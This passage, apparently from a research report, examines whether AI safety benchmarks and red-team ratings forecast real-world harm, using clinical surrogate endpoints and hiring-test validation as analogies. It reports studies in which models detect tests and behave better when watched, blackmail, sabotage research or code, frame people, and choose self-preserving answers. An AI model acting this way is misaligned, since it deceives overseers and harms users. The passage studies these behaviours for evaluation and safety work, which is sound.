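where p, which can range from −1 to 1, is the partial correlation between the benchmark and harm among models that the experts rate equally. If the benchmark carries no information about harm beyond what is in the expert rating, p is zero and the correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. It turns negative only if p falls below −0.77. Among equally rated models, those with the worse benchmark scores would then have to be much safer in use. If p is between −0.3 and 0.3, the correlation is between 0.24 and 0.56.

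A correlation of 0.40 with later harm is still a weak basis for a decision. If the measures are normally distributed, a benchmark that correlates at 0.8 with the experts' ratings ranks two randomly chosen models in the same order as the experts about 80 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.40, it identifies which of the two will do less harm 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

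The figure of 0.40 could be too low or too high, depending partly on which measure contains the errors. If the benchmark is a noisy copy of the experts' ratings, 0.40 is correct. If the benchmark is exact and the ratings are a noisy copy of it, the benchmark correlates with harm at 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, and forecasts harm better than the experts do. Repeating the ratings and the benchmark runs would help the developer distinguish these cases.

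### Drugs that improved the wrong measure

A medical trial that counts deaths may take years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint instead, such as tumour size. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, describes the standard that Ross Prentice set in 1989: a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and an effect on the surrogate must bring an effect on the outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received must also give them no further information about the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guide for people who plan trials, describes these criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical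 use.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can go wrong. Survivors of a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. When the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) appeared, doctors knew of this risk but not whether suppressing the extra beats with drugs reduced it. The researchers recruited survivors with at least six extra beats an hour, confirmed that a drug could suppress the beats in each patient, and randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo.

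The CAST investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early. According to Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The trial admitted only patients whose surrogate improved with treatment.

Extra heartbeats can predict death without causing it. For example, damage to the heart muscle may cause both, and a drug that suppresses the extra beats leaves the damage in place and may harm the heart in some other way. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that Prentice's criteria ignore such common causes. This can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with a better surrogate do better, but the treatment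 worsens the outcome.

A surrogate's failure in one setting is also limited evidence about other settings. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to patients with other heart conditions, who were not studied in CAST. Likewise, a benchmark that fails to forecast harm in one product may still forecast it in another.

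Statisticians now look for evidence both that patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes and that treatments that improve the surrogate improve the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two using the example of breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery. Patients whose tumours have disappeared by the time of surgery live longer on average, but in randomised trials, new treatments that made more tumours disappear did not produce matching gains in survival.

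### From patients and trials to answers and models

In the analogy with clinical trials, a model's answer corresponds to a patient, and a change in the model's training corresponds to a treatment. A judge model may be good at identifying which answers lead to harm, yet the developer may learn little about whether new training reduced harm from a change in the number of answers it flags.

Suppose users come to harm after 4 per cent of the answers the judge flags and 0.1 per cent of those it passes. The judge flags 2 per cent of the old model's answers, so about 178 answers in every 100,000 lead to harm. New training halves the flagged share. If the newly passed answers are as safe as the other passed ones, harm falls to 139 per 100,000. But if the training only changed the wording of those answers, so that they are just as dangerous but the judge no longer flags them, harm stays at 178, even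 though flagged answers from the new model are still far more dangerous than passed ones.

A check based on Prentice's criteria could catch this. Once the developer knows the judge's verdict, knowing which model wrote the answer should not help predict harm. In the example it does help, because 100 of every 100,000 passed answers from the old model lead to harm, compared with 139 from the new one. Harm is hard to trace to single answers, so experts could instead label a sample of passed answers from both models.

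The correlation across twelve models has a similar weakness, because it compares finished models from companies that differ in many ways. A careful company may train its models to do well on the benchmark and also run better filters and respond faster to complaints. Its models would have good scores and few incidents, so a customer could reasonably use the benchmark to choose a supplier. But a careless company that copied only the training would improve its score without improving its filters or its response to complaints.

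To find out whether improving the score reduces harm, the developer has to compare changes in both over a series of releases. Medical statisticians make the equivalent comparison across trials, and *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, cites a minimum of ten. Its researchers had two, so they divided the hospitals by region into 28 groups and treated each as a small trial. A developer could similarly divide each release by country or product, but the data would still cover only a few changes to its training.

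The required agreement is also high. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a review of cancer research, accepted a surrogate outright only if treatment effects on it explained at least 60 per cent of the variation in effects on survival, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. A correlation of 0.40 explains 16 per cent. The few comparable data on AI are discouraging. In Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT releases, OpenAI's conventional benchmark gave the right direction of change in 16 of 27 cases.

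### Five conditions, and whether the experts meet theirs

Agreement between the benchmark and the experts can reasonably stand in for a forecast if:

- the expert ratings are themselves linked to the later harm;
- models behave in tests as they do in use, or depart from it to the same extent;
- users, tools and safeguards stay similar;
- nobody has trained or selected models against the benchmark since the developer measured the correlation;
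- the harm is common enough for the developer to notice when the forecast is wrong.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a shorter list of conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from any test. The sample must be large enough, the inputs must resemble real ones, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the model rather than practice at passing. A developer who uses expert ratings to link a test to later harm also needs evidence that the experts can foresee that harm.

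The evidence that expert ratings predict later incidents is the weakest part of the case. No published study has linked red-team ratings of AI models to later incidents, and ratings of software flaws have poorly predicted which flaws attackers would use. The developer could compare its experts' ratings with production misbehaviour rates, but twelve models would be too few for a firm conclusion. If the observed correlation were 0.5, its 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.83, and the developer would need 16 models for the interval to exclude zero.

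Anyone who has outcomes for those models can correlate the benchmark with the outcomes directly, without the expert ratings. The two-step argument is therefore most useful for a new benchmark, when the experts have a record of foreseeing harm in older models and those models are no longer available to test. But then the two correlations come from different models, and the correlation between the benchmark and outcomes is no longer guaranteed to fall even within the wide interval from −0.12 to 0.92. The developer has to argue that experts who foresaw the harms of older models, such as chatbots, can also foresee those of newer ones, such as agents.

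The people who record the outcomes should not know the earlier ratings. The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which US agencies wrote for employers whose tests may discriminate, require safeguards to keep test scores from influencing judgements of employees' work. An incident reviewer who knows the red team rated a model dangerous may likewise judge a borderline case more severely.

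### Behaviour in tests and in use

Models can usually tell a conventional test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work, in fresh sessions, and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of the test records as tests, depending on the kind of test, and mistook 5.38 per cent of the real conversations for tests. The tests included mathematics problems and coding tasks as well as safety scenarios. The format was often enough to identify a test, as with an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

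These figures measure what a model can detect when asked, not whether it noticed the test while taking it or behaved differently as a result. The team therefore also searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning. In safety scenarios, it explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It reasoned more generally about how someone might oversee or grade it, which the team calls metagaming, in 62 to 76 per cent of the safety scenarios and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. A monitor also judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in the safety scenarios than in replayed conversations.

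Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* put models in fictional workplace dilemmas. One model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real. This fits the idea that recognising a test improves behaviour but doesn't prove it, because the study didn't randomly assign what the model believed, and the scenarios it found believable may have differed in other ways.

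Better behaviour in tests distorts a ranking of models only if some improve more than others, as with faking by job applicants. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations of a certain kind and model B in 6 per cent. If A's rate falls by 80 per cent in tests and B's by 20 per cent, A misbehaves in 2 per cent of tests and B in 4.8 per cent, so A looks safer even though it is more dangerous in real use.

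*Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* found no significant loss of validity among applicants, but the developer has more reason to worry. An applicant can fake a questionnaire, but supervisors then watch the person's work for months, whereas both measures in the developer's study are tests. A model that can detect the benchmark may well detect the red team too, since an expert who spends two days asking about toxins does not look like an ordinary user.

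Evaluation awareness can raise the agreement between the benchmark and the experts while lowering the agreement of both with later behaviour. Suppose the amount by which models behave better in tests varies across models as much as their behaviour in use does, and is unrelated to it. If the benchmark and the experts both measure behaviour under test without error, they correlate perfectly with each other but at only 0.71 with behaviour in use. Adding experts or prompts would not raise the correlation with behaviour in use.

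The developer can look for this by comparing each model's scores on the benchmark and on the same requests rewritten to look like ordinary messages. It can also compare the benchmark with replayed conversations, which GPT-5.2 classified as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. If the gap is similar for all twelve models, the ranking is probably sound. A model with a much larger gap than the others needs separate treatment, whatever the overall correlation.

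### Training against the benchmark

A correlation describes models as they were when the developer measured it. Once a company trains a model on material that resembles the benchmark, the score can improve even if the behaviour it used to indicate does not.

Anthropic has published an unusually direct experiment on this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with a test that offers a model an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an opportunity 22 per cent of the time. The team generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it declined the opportunity:

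| Training material | Rate on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that decline | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same approach with almost three times as much material | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like those in the test made misalignment almost disappear on the test but did not reduce it on a separate set of automated audits that the team had kept out of training, so the test results alone would be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

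Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It was one of only two production models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with other methods. New scenarios continue to reveal problems across the industry: *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

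A better score after training sometimes reflects an improvement that extends beyond the test. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Sonnet 4 on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These chats looked nothing like the test, since the model had no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. Training on them reduced the rate on the test as much as training on scenarios that resembled it, with one twenty-eighth of the material, and this model also did better on the broader audit. The developer therefore needs to know how a model's score improved. Because the experiment only compares one company's tests with each other, it doesn't show how much either kind of training changed behaviour in real use.

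Companies can also exploit a benchmark without training on it, by choosing the version of a model that scores best. If a developer has twenty candidate versions that are equally safe in use, the best score will, on average, be 1.9 standard deviations better than the mean through luck alone. If the versions do differ in safety, and the score correlates at 0.40 with harm, choosing the best of twenty reduces expected harm by about 0.75 standard deviations, which is well under half of the 1.9 standard deviation improvement in the score.

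The remedy is to keep some prompts secret and regularly write new ones, in different formats as well as different words. If a model's score improves by 20 points on the old prompts but only 3 on the new ones, the developer should stop relying on the old correlation for that model. It should also ask its training teams whether they have used the benchmark, or anything generated to resemble it, since it last measured the correlation.

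### Changes in use and rare harms

A benchmark that stays accurate on every kind of request can still rank models wrongly if the mix of requests changes. Suppose model A fails in 2 of every 10,000 chats and 30 of every 10,000 agent tasks, while model B fails in 4 and 10 respectively. If agent tasks are 5 per cent of use, A is safer, with 3.4 failures per 10,000 uses to B's 4.3. If their share rises to 20 per cent, B is safer, with 5.2 failures to A's 7.6, even though neither model has changed.

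Williams and colleagues list ordinary events that can alter the mix, including news, school terms, new connections to other companies' software and changes to privacy settings. A new safeguard can also change the ranking if it stops more of one model's failures than another's.

The EEOC guidelines let an employer rely on another firm's validity study only if an analysis of each job shows that people in both jobs do substantially the same major tasks. Even then, the employer may not rely on the study if other differences are likely to affect validity significantly. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a job analysis is a breakdown of what users ask a model to do, which tools it has and which filters it runs behind. A correlation measured on chatbots would not carry over to an agent that sends emails and moves money, even if both products run on the same model.

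The developer will discover that a forecast has failed only if the harm is common enough. It needs to examine about 230,000 conversations with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a harm rate of 10 per 100,000 conversations from one of 20 per 100,000. If the harm is a thousand times rarer, it needs about 230 million. The test before release also reveals less about rarer harms. Kaur calculates how far 520 prompts without a harmful answer should lower the odds that the harm rate is a given value rather than half that value. The odds fall to about a fourteenth of what they were when the two rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, but by less than a quarter when they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent.

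### Matching the evidence to the decision

The developer has to decide about its thirteenth model before it can check all of this. The EEOC guidelines sensibly allow an employer to keep using a test that isn't fully validated if it already has substantial evidence of validity and has started a study that should supply the rest within a reasonable time. If the study fails to show validity, the employer can't cite this rule in its defence. The developer could similarly let the benchmark inform this release if it is already collecting production misbehaviour rates for the earlier models and has written down what result would make it stop.

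Under the guidelines, evidence good enough for a pass mark may be too weak for a ranking, because an employer who ranks applicants treats every extra point as meaningful. For AI models, a pass mark often needs more evidence than a ranking, because it depends on the level of harm as well as the order of the models.

The guidelines also don't set an expiry date for validity studies. They tell employers to consider how the job and the labour market have changed. AI products can change more in a month than most jobs do in years, so the developer should tie revalidation to particular events rather than wait for an annual review.

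| Use of the score | Evidence that suffices | What to monitor after release | What should trigger revalidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models experts examine first | Correlation with expert ratings on similar models | Expert checks of a random sample of models with good scores | Experts find a serious fault in a model with a good score |
| Checking whether a new version is safer than the last | Agreement with experts within the same model family, on both old and new prompts | Expert labels for answers that the judge passed, from both versions | Training on material like the benchmark, or a much larger gain on old prompts than on new ones |
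| Ranking models by expected misbehaviour in use | Correlation with production misbehaviour rates for earlier models in similar products | Rates for each kind of misbehaviour, with the same judge for every model | New tools, a new group of users, or two models in the wrong order by a clear margin |
| Setting a pass mark for release | Expert verdicts on models near the mark, and acceptable rates in use for earlier models that narrowly passed | Misbehaviour rates of models that narrowly passed | A model that passed exceeds the acceptable rate |
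| Forecasting how often a fault will occur | Representative prompts, a judge with known error rates, and past forecasts that proved accurate | The measured rate against the forecast | An error larger than the developer allowed for in advance, or a change of judge or software |
| Ruling out a catastrophic harm | No correlation suffices; the developer needs other evidence, such as direct tests of its safeguards | Attempted misuse and near misses | Any confirmed way round a safeguard, or a new dangerous capability |

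## Harms too rare for either kind of study

When a benchmark fails to predict a common fault, such as made-up facts, the developer finds out after release and can improve the prediction for the next model. Developers can't take this approach with a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. A predictive study would need several catastrophes, spread over different models, before anyone could calculate a correlation.

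A concurrent study may not help either, because all twelve models may refuse every request for help with a weapon, whether from the benchmark or the experts. The developer then has two sets of results with no failures and must work out how much evidence of safety they provide.

### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at a higher rate p₁ or at a lower rate p₀. If the prompts are independent, the chance that n prompts all produce harmless answers is (1 − p)^n, so the ratio for a clean result is

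[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n.

The developer multiplies its previous odds on the higher rate by this ratio to get its new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's failure rate per prompt is either 0.001 or 0.0005, a clean result is (0.999 / 0.9995)^520, or 0.77, times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. A developer who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50 to 44 per cent after a clean result. The evidence is weak because a model with the higher rate would still pass all 520 prompts 59 per cent of the time.

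Clean results are much more informative about common harms. If the rates are 0.01 and 0.005, 458 clean prompts reduce the odds on the higher rate tenfold, which takes the same developer from 50 to 9 per cent. Kaur's figures show how quickly the required number of prompts grows as the harm becomes rarer:

| Higher rate, tested against half that rate | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
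|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The stakes determine which column applies. Someone who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one needs the last column. If releasing the unsafe model is a million times worse, a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 276,000 clean prompts.

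Kaur also calculates a boundary below which clean results are nearly useless. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 prompts and is comparing one harm rate with half that rate, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and the scoring rule is fixed. Requiring a tenfold shift in the odds would raise the boundary to 4.6 in 100,000. Comparing the higher rate with a rate near zero, still with a twofold shift, would lower the boundary to about 0.7 in 100,000.

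Benchmark prompts are seldom independent, because designers often write many variations on one template. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The prompts may also differ from those attackers will send. Kaur found that two popular benchmarks bear very little resemblance to ordinary user messages, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

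Replaying real conversations can miss very rare harms. Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates above about 3 in 100,000, and they still consider conventional stress tests crucial for rarer risks.

If evaluators can reproduce a single harmful answer, it proves that the model is capable of giving it, which a clean result can't rule out. For help with a nerve agent, that proof may be enough to stop a release. One harmful answer is only weak evidence of how often the model gives them, though. In the example with rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, one harmful answer in 520 raises the odds on the higher rate by a factor of only 1.54.

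### Why a red team's success rate is not enough

Skilled attackers don't pick prompts at random, so their failure to break a model can be much stronger evidence than a clean benchmark. Kaur applies the same reasoning to a whole red-team campaign. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign breaks an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. If the campaign fails, it provides

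log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

bits of evidence for safety. Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

If a red-team campaign breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, its failure provides log₂(0.9 / 0.1), or 3.17 bits, of evidence that a model is safe. The odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts in the example with rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. If the campaign breaks 90 per cent of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence. If it breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones, its failure provides 0.58 bits. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90 per cent in all three cases.

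A red team might often "break" safe models because it counts vague or freely available information as a success, or because it has access that no real attacker would have. If the developer validates its benchmark against such a team, even perfect agreement shows only that the benchmark distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones as poorly as the team does. Before using expert ratings as the criterion for a rare harm, the developer should check that the experts find the harm in models that have it and rarely report it in models that don't.

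Each red-team campaign must count as a single trial, even when an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply. A second trial requires another team to start afresh. If both teams work from the same list of attacks, their two campaigns may provide less than twice the evidence of one.

Both rates are hard to estimate. To measure q₁, the developer needs a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. A control without safety training may also be far easier to break than a model that hides its abilities when it recognises a test. The estimate of q₁ would then be too high, and a failed attack on the real target would seem more reassuring than it is.

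Measuring q₀ requires models that the developer knows to be safe, and the developer can't establish that for a capable model. A small model that lacks the dangerous knowledge would qualify, but it is a poor substitute for a large one that has the knowledge and refuses requests for it. When no estimate of q₀ is available, Kaur recommends using an upper bound, which gives a cautious figure for the strength of the evidence.

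Estimates of q₁ and q₀ from a small number of campaigns are very uncertain. If the experts break nine of ten unsafe controls and one of ten safe ones, the 95 per cent intervals are about 56 to 99.7 per cent for q₁, the break rate for unsafe controls, and 0.3 to 44 per cent for q₀, the rate for safe ones. At the unfavourable ends of both intervals, a failed campaign provides only about 0.3 bits of evidence, compared with 3.17 bits at the observed rates. At two days per campaign, these 20 campaigns would take 40 team-days.

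### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

A prompt that produced a harmless answer may still have come close to producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast the worst prompt in a release from a much smaller evaluation. The method has four steps:

1. For each evaluation prompt, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour.
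2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a probability above about 0.2 per cent, and one in 100,000 above about 1.7 per cent. An evaluation that tried 1,000 of these prompts once each would almost certainly have found nothing.

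The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on each. For four Claude models, the team used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

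The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A developer can't tell in advance which group its forecast belongs to.

These tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because the researchers could calculate it without generating any answers. But a model can give dangerous help in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Three-quarters of the time, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50 per cent.

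Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller on questions where no evaluation prompt had pushed the probability above 50 per cent, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. These are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

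The largest extrapolation in the study was a thousandfold, whereas a released model may receive billions of requests. The method also assumes that evaluation prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which attackers violate when they adapt to a model.

### Forecasts that were too low

A later test was less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to 85,601 real user prompts labelled toxic in WildChat. They measured the probability that each of eleven open-weight models would begin its reply with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability for the worst prompt was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

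This was a hard test because the forecasts used only 44 prompts, less than half the number in the smallest evaluation by Jones and colleagues. It also concerned one mild behaviour. For a very similar score on one of the eleven models, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, while those from 5,000 or 25,000 were too high. Forecasts of answer length and of a toxicity rating from 5,000 prompts were also too high on average, possibly because those scores were approaching a ceiling. Since forecasts can be too low or too high, the developer can't simply add a fixed safety margin.

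Schwarzer and Niekum explain how a rare kind of prompt can make the forecast far too low. In one of their artificial tests, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. A line fitted only to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the attacks. If a model's behaviour on common inputs is unrelated to its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only the common inputs can forecast how it will behave on the rare ones.

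Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of about 60 and 14. The first attempts on real prompts made the models useless, with replies that were mostly asterisks, but a gentler version avoided this. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may improve the score without becoming safer, as can happen with a benchmark.

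### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Evaluators can also estimate the probability of a rare event by sampling in a way that makes it more common, then correcting the estimate for that change. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request.

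Sampling only one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests harmfully when sampled once per request. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

To avoid so much sampling, the team altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives harmful answers 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe version 1 time in 5. The average weight of a harmful answer is then 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original would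 have a 5 per cent chance of finding a harmful answer.

In tests on five open-weight models, the estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The estimated risk could change greatly with the wording of a request. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19 per cent chance when the request was paraphrased in one particular way.

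Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of 7,725 paraphrased requests to forecast the worst-case risk in the other 70 per cent, with good results. This was an easy test, because the second set was only slightly more than twice as large as the first. The random split presumably also put paraphrases of the same request in both sets.

The method needs access to the model's weights, which the developer has but an outside auditor may not. As in deployment simulation, the judge's false alarms can make a rare harm look much more common than it is.

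A more dangerous error occurs when the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model has two ways to give harmful help, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. If the unsafe version often uses the first and almost never the second, 500 samples will probably include only the first, and the estimate will be half the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. If an answer of the second kind does appear, its weight may be so large that the estimate becomes very unstable.

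Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event without access to the model's weights by splitting the event into a chain of less rare ones. If a tenth of prompts reach a first level of severity, a tenth of those reach a second, and a tenth of those reach a third, the probability of reaching the third level is 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 produce extremely long answers. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

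### Expert judgement without outcomes

All these methods estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer. Whether a catastrophe follows also depends on who asks, what else they need and whether anyone stops them. Risk analysts often ask experts about these factors.

One reason to rely on experts is that the developer has to decide whether to release the model anyway. Releasing it without an estimate implies that the risk is acceptable but hides the reasoning. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points to the nuclear industry, which also uses expert estimates for rare accidents. In its procedure, researchers divide an attack into steps and ask experts how much a model of a given ability would help with each. The experts first answer alone, giving a range for each estimate, and then discuss their reasons with skilled forecasters. Researchers may be able to test some of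 these steps by experiment even when they can't test the whole attack.

A rough estimate can also be good enough for some decisions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities. That increase amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year. Even if the experts overstated it tenfold, the increase would be 120 expected deaths a year, which might still justify a cheap safeguard.

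The objection to such numbers is that nobody can check them and experts disagree about them. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and generalists with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that experts may give too much weight to a recent or much-discussed failure.

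Some expert estimates are hard to take literally. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years for each of 18 kinds of AI risk, out of 24. Its examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent or more. The risks surely overlap, and the financial threshold is easier to reach than the number of deaths, but a developer still could not use these figures directly in a risk calculation.

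Some expert forecasts about AI can now be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists gave probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks. Superforecasters gave 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters did so by more, despite their better general record. But all three results depended on the same rapid progress, so these errors may reflect little more than one mistake.

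Testing experts' predictions about steps on the way to a catastrophe would be more informative. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes such a study, in which 77 forecasters, including 17 virology experts, predicted the results of a randomised trial. The trial measured whether language models helped novices do laboratory work in molecular biology. Researchers can check the experts' judgement against the trial's results without waiting for an attack.

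Expert judgement is a reasonable basis for choosing which dangers to test and which safeguards to build, because those choices can still be right when an estimate is off by a factor of ten. It is a much weaker basis for certifying that a model won't contribute to a catastrophe. For harms below the boundary, Kaur recommends that evaluators say openly that clean results can't certify safety and name the other evidence they rely on. Kaur calculated how much evidence a clean benchmark provides, but nobody has yet done the same for an expert estimate. The developer should also check whether its experts' low estimate rests on their own failed attacks. If it does, the estimate and the red-team rating are the same evidence, and the developer should count it only once.
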